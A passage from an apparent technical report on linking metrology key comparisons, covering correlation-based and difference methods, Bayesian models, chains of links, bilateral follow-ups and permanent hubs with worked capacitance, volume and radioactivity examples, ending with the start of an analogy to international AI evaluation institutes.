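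The other participants' regional results are not used to calculate h, so a badly wrong value from one of them cannot distort the link for the others.

### A comparison of 20-litre volumes

Cox and Shirono tested the methods on APMP.FF-K4, an Asia-Pacific comparison in which laboratories measured the volume of a vessel holding about 20 litres. Its parent was the worldwide comparison CCM.FF-K4. Two laboratories took part in both, and each used the same reference standard and instrument both times. The analysts of the regional comparison had taken these laboratories' correlation coefficients to be 0.8.

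The figures below are in millilitres, and x and y are deviations from 20,000 ml. The last column is the value of h calculated from each laboratory alone using Cox and Shirono's method.

| Laboratory | x | u(x) | y | u(y) | x − y | β | h from this laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.60 | 0.17 | −7.06 | 0.31 | 12.66 | 1.46 | 12.63 |
| 2 | 5.59 | 0.22 | −7.13 | 0.22 | 12.72 | 0.80 | 12.74 |

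The KCRV is 5.670 ml, with a standard uncertainty of 0.071. The correction is large because the two comparisons used different vessels.

Cox and Shirono's method gives h = 12.700 ml. The weighted mean of differences, as Decker and colleagues calculate it, gives 12.701 ml, and the method of Elster and colleagues gives 12.704 ml. The standard uncertainty of h is 0.108 ml, about 27 times the largest difference between these values. All three methods give the same deviation, to the nearest 0.01 ml, for each of the nine institutes that needed a link. Only one of the nine disagrees with the KCRV. Its deviation is −2.94 ml, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.97 ml.

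Two institutes can each agree with the KCRV and still disagree with each other. One regional participant was 0.42 ml above the KCRV and one worldwide participant was 0.63 ml below it. Each agreed with the KCRV, but they differ from each other by 1.05 ml, which is more than the expanded uncertainty of 0.99 ml.

These are not the official results. The worldwide comparison circulated three vessels and averaged their reference values. Cox and Shirono used the data for only one vessel, which they chose because its reference value was a weighted mean, as their formulas require.

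The methods agree here because the linking laboratories were only 0.07 and 0.08 ml from the KCRV, so there was little bias to carry over. With both correlation coefficients set to 0, Cox and Shirono's method gives 12.777 ml and the weighted mean of differences gives 12.694 ml. The 0.083 ml gap is still less than half the standard uncertainty of h, which would then be about 0.19 ml.

Holding the KCRV fixed also makes little difference, because letting the fit adjust it would only move it from 5.670 to about 5.663 ml, a tenth of its uncertainty.

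Laboratory 1's β of 1.46 needs checking. It carries over more than the whole deviation because the laboratory's uncertainty was almost twice as large in the regional comparison. With these uncertainties, an error of the same size in both comparisons could produce a correlation of at most 0.17/0.31, or 0.55. A correlation of 0.8 makes sense only if the shared error was larger in the regional comparison. The deviation was too small for this to matter here, but analysts using the method should check each correlation coefficient against the two uncertainties.

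### A case in which the method decides the verdict

To show when the choice does matter, Cox and Shirono invented a comparison with a single linking laboratory. Five laboratories take part in the worldwide comparison. Laboratory 1, the link, reports 0.0 with a standard uncertainty of 0.5, and each of the other four reports −1.3 with a standard uncertainty of 1.0. The KCRV is the weighted mean, −0.65, so laboratory 1 is 0.65 above it. The expanded uncertainty of that difference is 0.69, so laboratory 1 narrowly passes with an En of 0.94.

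In the regional comparison, laboratory 1 again reports 0.0 with an uncertainty of 0.5. A new participant reports 1.9 with an uncertainty of 1.0. Its linked result depends on the method and on r, the correlation between the two results of laboratory 1:

| r | Cox and Shirono: d | U(d) | En | Full difference: d | U(d) | En |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 2.19 | 0.87 | 2.55 | 2.30 | 1.11 |
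| 0.4 | 2.16 | 2.17 | 0.99 | 2.55 | 2.21 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 2.42 | 2.12 | 1.14 | 2.55 | 2.12 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 2.55 | 2.08 | 1.23 | 2.55 | 2.08 | 1.23 |

When r is 0, the participant passes under Cox and Shirono's method and fails under the full difference, although both use the same measurements. The verdicts differ for any r up to about 0.4.

The full-difference method assumes that the 0.65 is a bias that laboratory 1 still had when it measured the regional standard. The participant was 1.9 above laboratory 1, so this method puts it 2.55 above the KCRV. In Cox and Shirono's method, r = 0 means that none of laboratory 1's errors carried over from the worldwide comparison to the regional one, so the best guess for its error in the regional comparison is zero. The participant's deviation is then its difference from laboratory 1, 1.9, and the laboratory's worldwide result isn't used.

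If the uncertainty budget is complete, assuming a lasting bias nearly contradicts stating that r is 0. An r of 0 means that every source of error in the budget changed between the comparisons, so the 0.65 can persist only if the laboratory has an error missing from its budget. Such errors do occur, and finding them is one purpose of a key comparison. The decision to correct therefore depends on whether to trust the budget of a laboratory that passed its test.

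Trusting the budget is harder to justify when nobody has worked out r. Cox and Shirono found that comparison reports often lack correlation data. In one comparison of vibration measurements, the analysts treated the results as uncorrelated because they had no information about the correlation. If r were set to 0 for lack of data, Cox and Shirono's method would discard the whole deviation, even if the laboratory had used the same instrument and calibration both times. If laboratory 1 had a lasting bias of 0.65, every linked result in the region would then come out 0.65 too low. Cox and Shirono confine their method to cases where someone has reported or assessed the correlation.

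The coefficient can also vary within one laboratory. In a comparison of lamps at wavelengths from 250 to 2,500 nm, the budgets implied a coefficient of about 0.8 for one laboratory at short wavelengths and about 0.4 at long ones. In the invented example, 0.8 leads to a fail and 0.4 to a narrow pass.

If participants separate their systematic and random uncertainties, an analyst can calculate r from their uncertainty budgets. For the two laboratories in the earlier example of CCPR's weights, r would be 0.97 for A, whose uncertainty was mostly systematic, and 0.06 for B, whose uncertainty was mostly random. CCPR carries over the full deviation of both but gives B only 8 % of the weight. Cox and Shirono would carry over almost all of A's deviation and almost none of B's, and give B about 10 % of the weight. B's deviation hardly affects the link under either method. The choice of method has a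 large effect only when a single laboratory provides the link or when all the linking laboratories have mostly random errors.

In the invented case, Laboratory 1 also has an unusually large weight in the KCRV, one half, so it has pulled the value towards itself. Without Laboratory 1, the KCRV would be −1.3 and the laboratory's deviation would be 1.3 instead of 0.65. Possolo's task group recommended such leave-one-out calculations to check whether one laboratory has too much influence. The evidence of a bias is no stronger, because the expanded uncertainty of the deviation also doubles and En stays at 0.94. But the size of any bias is much less certain than the deviation of 0.65 suggests.

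Cox and Shirono recommend that the Consultative Committee choose a method to suit its purpose. For a pass-or-fail test of a participant's claimed uncertainty, their method avoids blaming the participant for the linking laboratory's chance errors. When customers use the deviation as a correction, as they do with clocks, the full difference is the more natural choice.

### Linking laboratories that disagree

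These methods all assume that the linking laboratories' estimates of h agree within their uncertainties. When they do not, at least one laboratory has understated its uncertainty or changed since the worldwide comparison, and the data seldom show which.

The simplest remedy is to leave the laboratory out of the link. BIPM's rules seldom let a participant withdraw a discrepant result from the report, but a laboratory can stay in the report and keep its degree of equivalence without serving as a link. Possolo's task group wanted a documented, substantive reason before anyone excludes a result from a KCRV calculation. It argued that statistical tests should draw attention to a result but should not decide whether to exclude it. The same standard makes sense for links, because an analyst who drops whichever laboratories disagree will always be left with ones that agree.

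Álvarez and Bastida used a statistical rule that excluded gauge blocks for which CENAM's En was above 1. This rule fits Cox and Shirono's model, in which a failed test contradicts the assumption that the laboratory has no bias. It fits the difference method less well, because a large but constant bias cancels in h. It still protects the link from a large one-off mistake, which would not cancel.

Excluding a linking laboratory is of little use when there are only two, because nobody can check the link that remains. Page and Vardeman, in *Using Bayes Methods and Mixture Models in Inter-laboratory Studies with Outliers*, consider it untenable in practice to ignore participants' results when calculating a reference value. They propose two Bayesian methods that allow for a small fraction of laboratories whose results are unlike the others'.

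Another remedy is to enlarge the uncertainties. Statisticians use the term dark uncertainty for an error source that appears in no laboratory's budget but shows up in the scatter of the results. In the Mandel–Paule procedure, the analyst adds the same variance to every result and increases it until chi-squared falls to its expected value. CCPR accepts this procedure as a source for the transfer uncertainty in its budgets. Chunovkina, Stepanov and Burmistrova (2016), in *Evaluation of inconsistent data*, instead recommend enlarging each laboratory's uncertainty individually. They hold that only institutes with consistent results can establish equivalence.

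The table shows how much the choice can matter for the 10-picofarad link. It gives h, in parts per million with standard uncertainties, recalculated for four treatments of the French laboratory that withdrew from the link. The calculation assumes that none of the laboratory's uncertainty was common to the two comparisons.

| Treatment of the French laboratory | h | u(h) | Chi-squared | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
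| left out, as published | 0.007 | 0.020 | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| kept, uncertainties unchanged | −0.024 | 0.019 | 30 | 12.6 |
| kept, its own uncertainty multiplied by 1.8 | −0.003 | 0.020 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| kept, dark uncertainty of 0.125 added to all seven | −0.042 | 0.055 | 6.0 | 12.6 |

If the uncertainties are left unchanged, keeping the French laboratory gives the smallest u(h) in the table, even though the data contradict it. This happens because u(h) is calculated only from the stated uncertainties, so disagreement between the results does not affect it.

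Adding dark uncertainty to all seven laboratories nearly triples u(h) and makes their weights more equal. NIST's weight falls from 41 % to 18 %, while the French laboratory's rises from 9 % to 15 %, so the laboratory that caused the problem gains influence over h. For the hypothetical precise laboratory in the earlier budget, the total expanded uncertainty would rise from 0.108 to 0.148.

Treating all the laboratories equally is fair if their uncertainty budgets are equally likely to be missing something. Here, the evidence pointed to one laboratory, whose two ways of measuring the same capacitance had given different results. Leaving that laboratory out or enlarging only its uncertainty is easier to defend, and both options give nearly the same h. Without such independent evidence, enlarging one laboratory's uncertainty amounts to assuming that its result is the wrong one.

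### The Bayesian common-laboratory model

Bodnar and Possolo applied a Bayesian model from a 2018 paper by Bodnar and Elster. It is a random-effects model, which treats the laboratories' biases as draws from a common distribution centred on zero. The analyst estimates the standard deviation of that distribution, τ, from the data along with the model's other unknowns. Bodnar and Possolo note that their model easily detects and accounts for dark uncertainty in either comparison.

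A model of this type offers a middle position on the linking laboratory's bias. If τ is 0, laboratories have no biases beyond their stated uncertainties, as Cox and Shirono assume. If τ is very large, a deviation is almost entirely real bias, and the link carries all of it over, as the difference method does. In between, with uncorrelated measurement errors, the link carries over roughly the share

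τ² / (τ² + u²)

where u is the linking laboratory's standard uncertainty. In the invented example u is 0.5, so a τ of 0.5 would carry over about half of the 0.65.

The data may not determine τ well. In that example, chi-squared for the five worldwide results is 3.4, slightly below its expected value of 4, so the Mandel–Paule estimate of τ is 0. But five results with uncertainties of 0.5 and 1.0 can hardly rule out a τ of 0.5. The answer then depends partly on the prior, the distribution of plausible values the analyst chooses for τ before seeing the data.

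Bodnar and Possolo tested the model on CCM.M-K7, a worldwide mass comparison of steel weights from 500 mg to 5 kg. They estimated the uncertainties of the heuristic and least-squares links by Monte Carlo simulation, and those of the Bayesian link by sampling from the model's joint distribution.

Random-effects models tend to move deviations closer to zero and reduce uncertainties whatever the data, as the Bayesian link did there. Suppose a laboratory is 1.2 mg from the KCRV with a standard uncertainty u of 0.5 mg, and the KCRV's own uncertainty is negligible. Its expanded uncertainty is 1.0 mg and its En is 1.2, so it fails. If τ is 0.5 mg, the model multiplies the deviation by τ²/(τ² + u²), which is 0.5, and the standard uncertainty by the square root of 0.5. The estimated bias becomes 0.6 mg, the expanded uncertainty 0.71 mg and En 0.85, so the laboratory passes.

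This shrinkage is legitimate if the laboratories' biases come from one distribution centred on zero. An extreme result is then more likely than not to be partly bad luck, and the shrunken estimates are closer to the truth on average. The extra precision comes from using the other laboratories' results to estimate how large a bias is plausible. For a laboratory that is unlike the rest, the model understates the bias and gives too small an uncertainty. Regional comparisons are prone to this because several participants may depend on the same primary laboratory or be new to the measurement. The model also makes one institute's degree of equivalence depend on how well the others performed, which is awkward for a figure meant to describe that institute.

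Wübbeler and Demeyer (2026), in *A study of prior sensitivity in random effects models*, tested how much such conclusions depend on the prior for τ. They tried several weakly informative priors in simulations and on data from a worldwide comparison of oxygen in nitrogen. Decisions based on 95 % credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of d ± U, were fairly stable, but decisions based on Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another, changed markedly with the prior. The stability of the intervals suggests that the smaller uncertainties do not come mainly from an arbitrary choice of prior. Changing the prior for τ does not test the assumption of a common distribution.

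BIPM's *CCM.M-K7, GULFMET.M.M-K7 and AFRIMETS.M.M-K7* gives the KCRV of CCM.M-K7 as the median of the results, which for the 500 mg weight is −0.00057 mg from nominal, with a standard uncertainty of 0.00033 mg. A median is less sensitive to outliers than a weighted mean, but it complicates any method because Cox and Shirono's formulas for the correlation between h and the KCRV would need adapting.

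Held-out results could show whether the smaller uncertainties are justified. An analyst would remove one linking laboratory's regional result, predict it from the remaining data, and count how often the 95 % interval contains it. The official links to CCM.M-K7 would allow few such tests. The Gulf comparison has two linking laboratories, INRIM and the Swiss institute METAS, and the African comparison has METAS and NIS of Egypt. With five weights, that gives at most ten predictions per region, and a laboratory's errors at different masses are probably related. Even if the errors were independent, intervals with true coverage of 95 % would typically miss none or one of the ten results, while intervals with 85 % coverage would miss one or two. An analyst would need to pool many comparisons to tell them apart.

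## Chains and networks of linked comparisons

The Czech institute CMI measured a 10-picofarad capacitor in the European comparison of the 1990s. The Japanese institute NMIJ measured a different one in the Asia-Pacific comparison about ten years later. Neither took part in the worldwide comparison, CCEM-K4, but both have results linked to it. CMI's result is 0.243 parts per million below the KCRV and NMIJ's is 0.124 above it, so the two results differ by 0.367 parts per million.

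Johnson (2009), in *APMP Key Comparison of Capacitance at 10 pF*, gives a rule for the uncertainty of such a difference:

u(d_i − d_j)² = u(d_i)² + u(d_j)² − 2 u(x_ref)² − 2 u_r²

Both deviations contain the same error in the KCRV, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the rule removes the KCRV's uncertainty from each. The last term likewise removes the uncertainty from a reference standard on which both institutes depend. The expanded uncertainties are 0.412 for CMI, 0.254 for NMIJ and 0.034 for the KCRV, so the expanded uncertainty of the difference is 0.48. The two institutes therefore agree, with an En of 0.76.

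The last term matters for the South African institute NMISA, which derives its capacitance from the BIPM. Johnson gives the difference between NMISA and the BIPM an expanded uncertainty of 0.238. Without that term, the rule would give 0.258.

### How uncertainty grows along a path

The path from CMI to NMIJ crosses two links, with the KCRV between them. In a chain of comparisons, a path can cross more. If each link is independent and has an expanded uncertainty of 0.040, about that of the European link, three links in a row contribute √3 × 0.040 = 0.069. If the three errors were identical, the contribution would be 3 × 0.040 = 0.120. One poor link dominates the others, so replacing one of the three independent links with a link of 0.200 raises the total from 0.069 to 0.208.

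The shape of the network therefore affects the uncertainty. If six regional comparisons formed a single row, each linked only to its neighbours, the two at the ends would be five links apart, and those links would add 0.089 to the uncertainty. If all six were linked to one central comparison, no two would be more than two links apart, and the links would add at most 0.057.

A chain of comparisons has less uncertainty when the same laboratory provides every link. Suppose a laboratory reports a, b, c and d in four successive comparisons. Its three links are a − b, b − c and c − d, which add up to a − d because the two middle measurements cancel. The whole chain therefore has about the same uncertainty as one link, provided the laboratory's scale stayed stable from the first comparison to the last.

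### The 10-picofarad family since 2002

By 2017, four regional comparisons had links to CCEM-K4, whose measurements BIPM dates to 1996–1998. The table uses the BIPM database entry for the whole family, except for the European dates, which come from the comparison itself.

| Regional comparison | Measurements | Years after CCEM-K4 | Linking laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUROMET.EM-K4 | 1995–1998 | none, they overlapped | BIPM, NIST, NMIA, NPL, PTB, VSL |
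| SIM.EM-K4 | 2003–2006 | 5 to 8 | NIST, NRC |
| APMP.EM-K4.1 | 2004–2006 | 6 to 8 | NMIA, NIM, VNIIM |
| COOMET.EM-K4 | 2006–2009 | 8 to 11 | PTB, VNIIM |

CCEM-K4 had 11 participants, and the four links gave 28 more institutes a deviation from its reference value. NIST, NMIA, PTB and VNIIM each served as a link for two regions, so the regional comparisons are also linked directly to one another. NMISA took part in both the European and the Asia-Pacific comparison, and its expanded uncertainty fell from 2.5 to 0.24 parts per million from one to the other.

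A linking laboratory's equipment and unit can change over such intervals. Between its measurements for CCEM-K4 in 1997 and for the Asia-Pacific comparison in 2005, the Russian institute VNIIM changed its measuring frequency, its bridge and the temperature of its standards. It also replaced two of the six capacitors that maintained its unit, and in March 2003 it corrected the unit by 0.20 parts per million. Johnson therefore adjusted VNIIM's worldwide deviation from −0.318 to −0.118 before calculating the link. The adjustment had little effect on the link because VNIIM had only 5 % of the weight, while the Australian and Chinese institutes had 47 % each.

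Johnson found that the results from the three linking laboratories scattered rather more than their uncertainties suggested, with a Birge ratio of 1.58, although they passed the chi-squared test. The excess scatter was probably smaller, because the uncertainties that Johnson lists for the laboratories imply a standard uncertainty of 0.025 for the correction, not the published 0.017, and a Birge ratio of about 1.1. The change would hardly matter to the participants. NMIJ's expanded uncertainty, for example, would be 0.257 instead of 0.254.

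### Two routes to the same institute

NMIJ also took part in the COOMET comparison, which gives it a second link to the KCRV. *Final Report on COOMET Key Comparison of Capacitance at 10 pF* (Velychko and Akhmadov, 2014) places NMIJ 0.425 parts per million above the KCRV, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.250. NMIJ therefore fails through this link, with an En of 1.70, although it passes through the Asia-Pacific comparison with an En of 0.49.

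The COOMET figure of 0.425 cannot be right. NMIJ's result was 0.400 above PTB's and 0.330 above VNIIM's. In the worldwide comparison, PTB's result was 0.004 below the KCRV and VNIIM's, after its correction, was 0.118 below. NMIJ is therefore 0.396 above the KCRV if linked through PTB alone and 0.212 above it if linked through VNIIM alone. Any weighted mean of the two must lie between these values.

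Two errors explain the excess. The weights of the two linking laboratories add up to 1.41 instead of 1. Velychko and Akhmadov also calculated the linking laboratories' deviations from the reference value for 1,000 hertz, but NMIJ's from the one for 1,592 hertz. With their stated uncertainties, weights that add up to 1 and a single reference value, NMIJ is 0.31 above the KCRV. Their formula for the expanded uncertainty gives 0.32, not 0.250, so NMIJ's deviation is just within it.

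The two routes then differ by 0.18. If NMIJ made the same errors on both occasions, only the links and the travelling capacitors can explain this difference. Their combined expanded uncertainty is about 0.29, so the routes agree. The COOMET capacitor was a weak point because its value jumped in 2009, probably after a shock on the way from PTB to Ukraine.

An institute with a single route has no such check, and neither does one whose routes all pass through the same laboratory, because an error there would affect every route.

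For power, Velychko (2018), in *Linking of Results of Key Comparisons CCEM-K5 and COOMET.EM-K5*, linked nine institutes through VNIIM and the Chinese institute NIM. The Turkish institute UME had already taken part in two European comparisons, so it has three results at the same test point. These are 15, 0 and −6 µW/VA, with expanded uncertainties of 77, 25 and 27 µW/VA, and they agree well. At another test point, however, the linking correction of −15.7 µW/VA moved UME's result from −12.0 to −27.7 µW/VA, just inside its expanded uncertainty of 28.9 µW/VA. Linking through VNIIM alone would have given a correction of −28.3 µW/VA, and linking through NIM alone would have given −11.0 µW/VA.

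The CCEM has since repeated the central comparison in the 10-picofarad family. *Comparison CCEM-K4.2017 of 10 pF and 100 pF Capacitance Standards* (Gournay, Chayramy and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of eight laboratories. The Canadian institute NRC, one of the two links for the Americas, was not among them, so NIST will be the only link from that region in the next Americas comparison.

### Follow-up bilateral comparisons

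Two institutes in the Asia-Pacific comparison told the pilot laboratory that they might want a bilateral comparison. The New Zealand laboratory MSL had withdrawn before its turn to measure. The Indian institute NPLI had clearly failed, with a result 1.060 parts per million below the KCRV and an expanded uncertainty of 0.752 parts per million.

In photometry, CCPR restricts who may have a bilateral comparison. The committee holds one only directly after a worldwide comparison, for a participant whose results had a problem and who wants to correct them. The regional organizations run all the others. An institute qualifies for one of these if it urgently needs evidence for a declared capability and no suitable worldwide or regional comparison will take place in time.

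The institute first has to approach the chair of its regional committee, who asks the other regions whether they are planning a comparison the institute could join. If two or three institutes have the same need, one pilot can handle them together. The rules are meant to save work for the few laboratories able to serve as links.

When a comparison has only two participants, it is hard to keep results secret, because the linking laboratory normally acts as pilot and would see the other laboratory's values. Both laboratories therefore send their results to the secretary of a CCPR working group as soon as they finish measuring. The secretary passes the data to the linking laboratory only when all the measurements are complete. The two laboratories then decide whether any lamp was too unstable to use, before the non-linking laboratory has seen any absolute results.

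As with INTI's gauge blocks, the pilot makes the link by adding the difference between the two institutes' results to the linking laboratory's deviation from the world reference value.

CCPR also accepts a linking laboratory that took part only in a regional comparison. An institute linked through that laboratory is two links from the KCRV, and any error in the regional link carries over to its result.

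A bilateral comparison lets an institute try again, which is fair if it has repaired its equipment. If nothing has changed, the second result is only another random draw from the same distribution. An institute that understates its uncertainty so badly that it fails half the time would fail twice in a row only a quarter of the time. Thomas suggests keeping the more recent result when an institute has two, as VNIIM did for ethanol in air. That rule doesn't depend on which result is more favorable, but an institute satisfied with its first result would have had little reason to ask for a second.

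### Choosing the best path

In 2001 Steele and colleagues at the Canadian institute NRC proposed using the most favourable result. They linked two mercury comparisons, CCT-K3 with 12 participants and EUROMET project 280 with 11. Four institutes took part in both. CCT-K3 has no key comparison reference value (KCRV), so they aimed to produce a table of differences between pairs of institutes.

For each linking laboratory, all the European results were shifted by the difference between that laboratory's two results. This put both comparisons on one scale and produced a complete table of 23 rows and 23 columns, in which each linking laboratory appears twice. Eight institutes had taken part only in CCT-K3 and seven only in the European project, so 56 pairs of institutes had never measured the same object. With four linking laboratories there were four tables, and each of these pairs received four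 different estimates.

The final table would list the estimate with the narrowest interval. The interval is the range around zero that should contain the difference between the two institutes' results 95 % of the time, so a large difference or a large uncertainty widens it.

They gave several reasons. Methods that fit all the data at once had forced them to treat laboratories differently or to revise degrees of equivalence already published. The Consultative Committees already tended to publish the best figure their data allowed. Above all, an institute must be able to improve its standing. If only worldwide comparisons counted, an institute with a poor result might wait ten years to correct it, and few institutes would volunteer as linking laboratories if a second comparison could only harm them.

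The last reason is good, but it supports using newer results, not more favourable ones. For example, in the 10-picofarad data, CMI and NMIJ differ by 0.367 parts per million when linked through all six European laboratories, with an interval of ±0.76. Linked through NPL alone, they differ by 0.266, with an interval of ±0.67. The rule would therefore select NPL, the laboratory whose correction was furthest from the others relative to its uncertainty. NIST, the most precise link, gives a difference of 0.382.

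The rule also makes real disagreements harder to find. Suppose each of four paths has an 80 % chance of revealing that two institutes disagree. The rule requires all four to reveal it, which would happen only 41 % of the time if the paths were independent. In practice the paths share the two institutes' own errors, so the chance is between 41 and 80 %.

Steele and colleagues defended choosing the smallest interval as similar to taking the median, since both require looking at all the estimates. But the smallest of several intervals tends to be too small, whereas a median is as likely to be too high as too low. They also mentioned choosing the estimate with the smallest uncertainty, or using a weighted mean. Either would avoid most of this bias, because the uncertainties do not depend on whether the results happened to fall close together.

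A table assembled from the best paths may also be inconsistent. If one laboratory links A to B and another links B to C, the two differences may not add up to the difference listed for A and C.

### Linking regions without a centre

The Consultative Committee for Length (CCL) has allowed some comparisons to run without a central comparison. *Comparison scheme applied in dimensional metrology* (Meli and Thalmann, 2020) describes this arrangement and the reasons for it. A link passes the uncertainty of the KCRV on to the regional results, so highly qualified institutes press for places in the worldwide comparison, which becomes too large. The artefacts are expensive and often come back damaged, and it is increasingly hard to find a pilot willing to donate a set for three years. The committee's members are also not always the most competent laboratories for a given quantity.

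Under the scheme, the regional organizations run the comparisons and admit institutes from other regions. Any two comparisons must share at least two competent laboratories. A working group of the CCL spreads the comparisons over time and makes sure they can be linked. Regions can choose artefacts and uncertainty levels to suit their participants.

Linking six regional comparisons directly to one another involves 15 pairs, each needing two shared laboratories, whereas a central comparison needs two for each of six links. The same two laboratories could cover all 15 pairs by taking part in all six comparisons, but this would be a heavy burden for them. With less overlap, some regions would be connected only through others, and uncertainty would build up along the chain.

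Meli and Thalmann call the laboratories that took part in more than one comparison a "virtual comparison", which replaces the missing central comparison. Lewis and Eves (2022), in *Running of MRA comparisons in length metrology*, instead define it as the CCL members among the participants of an inter-regional comparison. The second definition is looser because it can include members that took part in only one comparison and so don't link any.

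Each comparison has its own reference value, and there is no overall KCRV. Meli and Thalmann regard each reference value as the best available value for one imperfect object, not as a value of the metre. They argue that laboratories that agree with the reference value of their own comparison are comparable worldwide if the comparisons are consistent with one another. The CIPM questioned whether this met the rules of the mutual recognition arrangement, and Meli and Thalmann wrote the document partly in response. They point out that the usual scheme is also an idealization, because years often pass between a worldwide comparison and its regional successors.

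The committee accepts three ways of linking comparisons. One is to apply a numerical correction. Another is a visual check, in which analysts plot both comparisons on one graph and consider them linked if the shared laboratories, typically two or three, agree with the reference value in each.

The visual method's criterion is easy to meet. Suppose a shared laboratory with an expanded uncertainty of 40 nanometres gets a result 35 nanometres above one reference value and 35 below the other. It agrees with both, so the comparisons count as linked. If the laboratory's error was the same each time, the two reference values are 70 nanometres apart, and institutes from different comparisons that look identical on the graph differ by that much.

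*A Bayesian approach to the linking of key comparisons*, by Michael Krystek and Harald Bosse of PTB, presents the third way, distributed linking. It estimates both reference values at once from all the results, without ranking either comparison above the other. The two comparisons are linked only by the correlation between a shared laboratory's results in each. If such a laboratory is well above the reference value in one comparison and its errors tend to repeat, the calculation allows for a similar error in the other. Each reference value therefore also depends on measurements of the other comparison's object.

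A conformity test follows the calculation. The squared deviations, scaled by their uncertainties and correlations, should add up to no more than the number of results minus two. In a simulated example with 17 laboratories, four of which took part in both comparisons, the 21 results passed. Both reference values were slightly too high. Krystek and Bosse attributed this to the correlation coefficients, which they had estimated at 0.7 to 0.8 from small samples, although the simulation used 0.5.

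Krystek and Bosse's real example was less successful. Three institutes, CENAM, NIST and NRC, had taken part in both the first worldwide comparison of gauge blocks and one in the Americas, but nobody had reported the correlation between each institute's two results. Krystek and Bosse set every correlation to zero, while noting that this was certainly wrong, and the data failed the conformity test. With zero correlation, the equations also separate, so each reference value becomes the weighted mean of its own comparison and the shared laboratories no longer link the two. The method needs correlation data even more than the ordinary link does, because a difference between two results still provides a link when r is unknown.

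### Permanent hubs

In an ongoing comparison, the BIPM serves as the centre, comparing its standards with those of one national institute after another for as long as there is a need. According to Thomas, half of the 134 central comparisons with published results in 2005 were of this kind. In electricity and length, the reference value is the value of the BIPM's own standard, so it does not depend on which institutes take part.

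A regional comparison can join such a hub if the BIPM takes part in it. A European comparison of direct voltage at 1.018 volts connected 13 more laboratories in this way to the BIPM's Josephson standard, a quantum device that generates accurately known voltages. Linking to a hub still adds uncertainty. In another European comparison, of 10-volt standards, the link had an expanded uncertainty of 0.283 microvolts, which was about four times the link correction and more than the reference value's uncertainty of 0.2 microvolts.

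A permanent hub is especially useful for radioactivity measurements because the transfer standards decay. Yttrium-88 loses half its activity in about 107 days, so a sample cannot circulate among laboratories for years or be kept for the next comparison. The BIPM's international reference system solves this with ionization chambers, which produce a current when a radioactive sample is placed inside, and a set of long-lived radium sources.

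An institute measures the activity of its own sample and sends the sample to the BIPM. The BIPM compares the current the sample produces with the current from a radium source and converts the institute's figure into an "equivalent activity", which does not depend on how strong the sample was. If the institute overstates the sample's activity by 1 %, the equivalent activity is 1 % too high.

Institutes that made measurements decades apart can be compared. Between 1976 and 2005, 14 laboratories submitted 35 samples of yttrium-88, ranging from 400 kilobecquerels to 29 megabecquerels. The reference value, the plain average of the equivalent activities, was 6,893 kilobecquerels, with a standard uncertainty of 5 kilobecquerels, or 0.07 %.

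For the Asia-Pacific comparison, NMIJ filled ampoules with one yttrium-88 solution and distributed them to the participants, who measured them within a few months. NMIJ measured one ampoule and then sent it to the BIPM, whose measurement of it put all the participants' results on the BIPM's scale. In other comparisons, the BIPM has measured several or all of the ampoules and used a mean, which guards against a faulty ampoule.

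A permanent hub removes the gap between the worldwide comparison and the regional one, which was up to eleven years for the capacitors. But every path then runs through one set of instruments. If the chambers drifted in a way that the radium sources did not correct, new results would shift relative to old ones, and no other path would reveal the shift. The length committee has no comparable instrument for gauge blocks, because each laboratory's errors depend partly on the block.

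### Links to national comparisons

Most factories buy calibrations from accredited commercial laboratories, not from national institutes. These laboratories operate under the separate arrangement of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation and demonstrate their competence in national comparisons. If the national institute provides the reference measurement for these comparisons, it can also link them to the regional network.

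Velychko and Gordiyenko (2019), in *Linking results of RMO comparisons and inter-laboratory comparisons*, used a chain of two links for AC/DC voltage transfer, the small difference between an instrument's response to an alternating voltage and to a direct voltage of the same size. VNIIM links its bilateral comparison with the Ukrainian institute Ukrmetrteststandard to a COOMET key comparison. Ukrmetrteststandard then links a national comparison of four other laboratories to the bilateral one.

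At 1 kilohertz, VNIIM's result was −1.10 microvolts per volt in the key comparison and −0.50 in the bilateral one, so the correction is −0.60. Adding this correction to all the national results changes the Ukrainian institute's bilateral result from −2.00 to −2.60. The figures below are in microvolts per volt, with expanded uncertainties.

| Laboratory | National result | Linked result | En |
|---|---|---|---|
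| 2 | −26.7 ± 59.0 | −29.3 ± 59.2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6.2 ± 6.1 | 3.6 ± 7.6 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 14.1 ± 10.1 | 11.5 ± 11.0 | 1.04 |
| 5 | −48.7 ± 260.0 | −51.3 ± 260.0 | 0.20 |

The chain raised the uncertainty of laboratory 3 by 24 % but did not visibly change that of laboratory 5. Commercial laboratories usually have larger uncertainties than national institutes, so the extra links matter less for them, except for the best ones.

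The Ukrainian institute had also taken part in the key comparison, where its deviation was 0.00 with an expanded uncertainty of 4.04. Linking the national results directly through that comparison would not shift them. Laboratory 4 would still fail, with an En of 1.30, but laboratory 3 would have an En of 0.85 instead of 0.48.

Laboratory 5 passed at every frequency because its uncertainty was so large. At 100 kilohertz, its result differed from the reference value by about 1,420 microvolts per volt, with an expanded uncertainty of 3,140 and an En of 0.45. Velychko and Gordiyenko concluded that the laboratory needed to re-estimate its uncertainty.

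## What AI evaluation institutes have tested together so far

Several governments now have institutes that test AI models, and scores from different institutes, like calibration certificates from different laboratories, may not be comparable. If the Japanese institute gives one model 90 % on a test and the British institute gives another model 95 %, the second model may be better, or the two institutes may test differently. Evaluators from nine countries and the European Union have run joint tests relevant to this problem. A metrologist would ask whether several of them measured the same thing independently, how uncertain each result was, whether they agreed on a reference value, and whether an evaluator that did not take part could later be compared with those that did.

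### The network

These evaluators belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Officials launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*). According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, founded the network.

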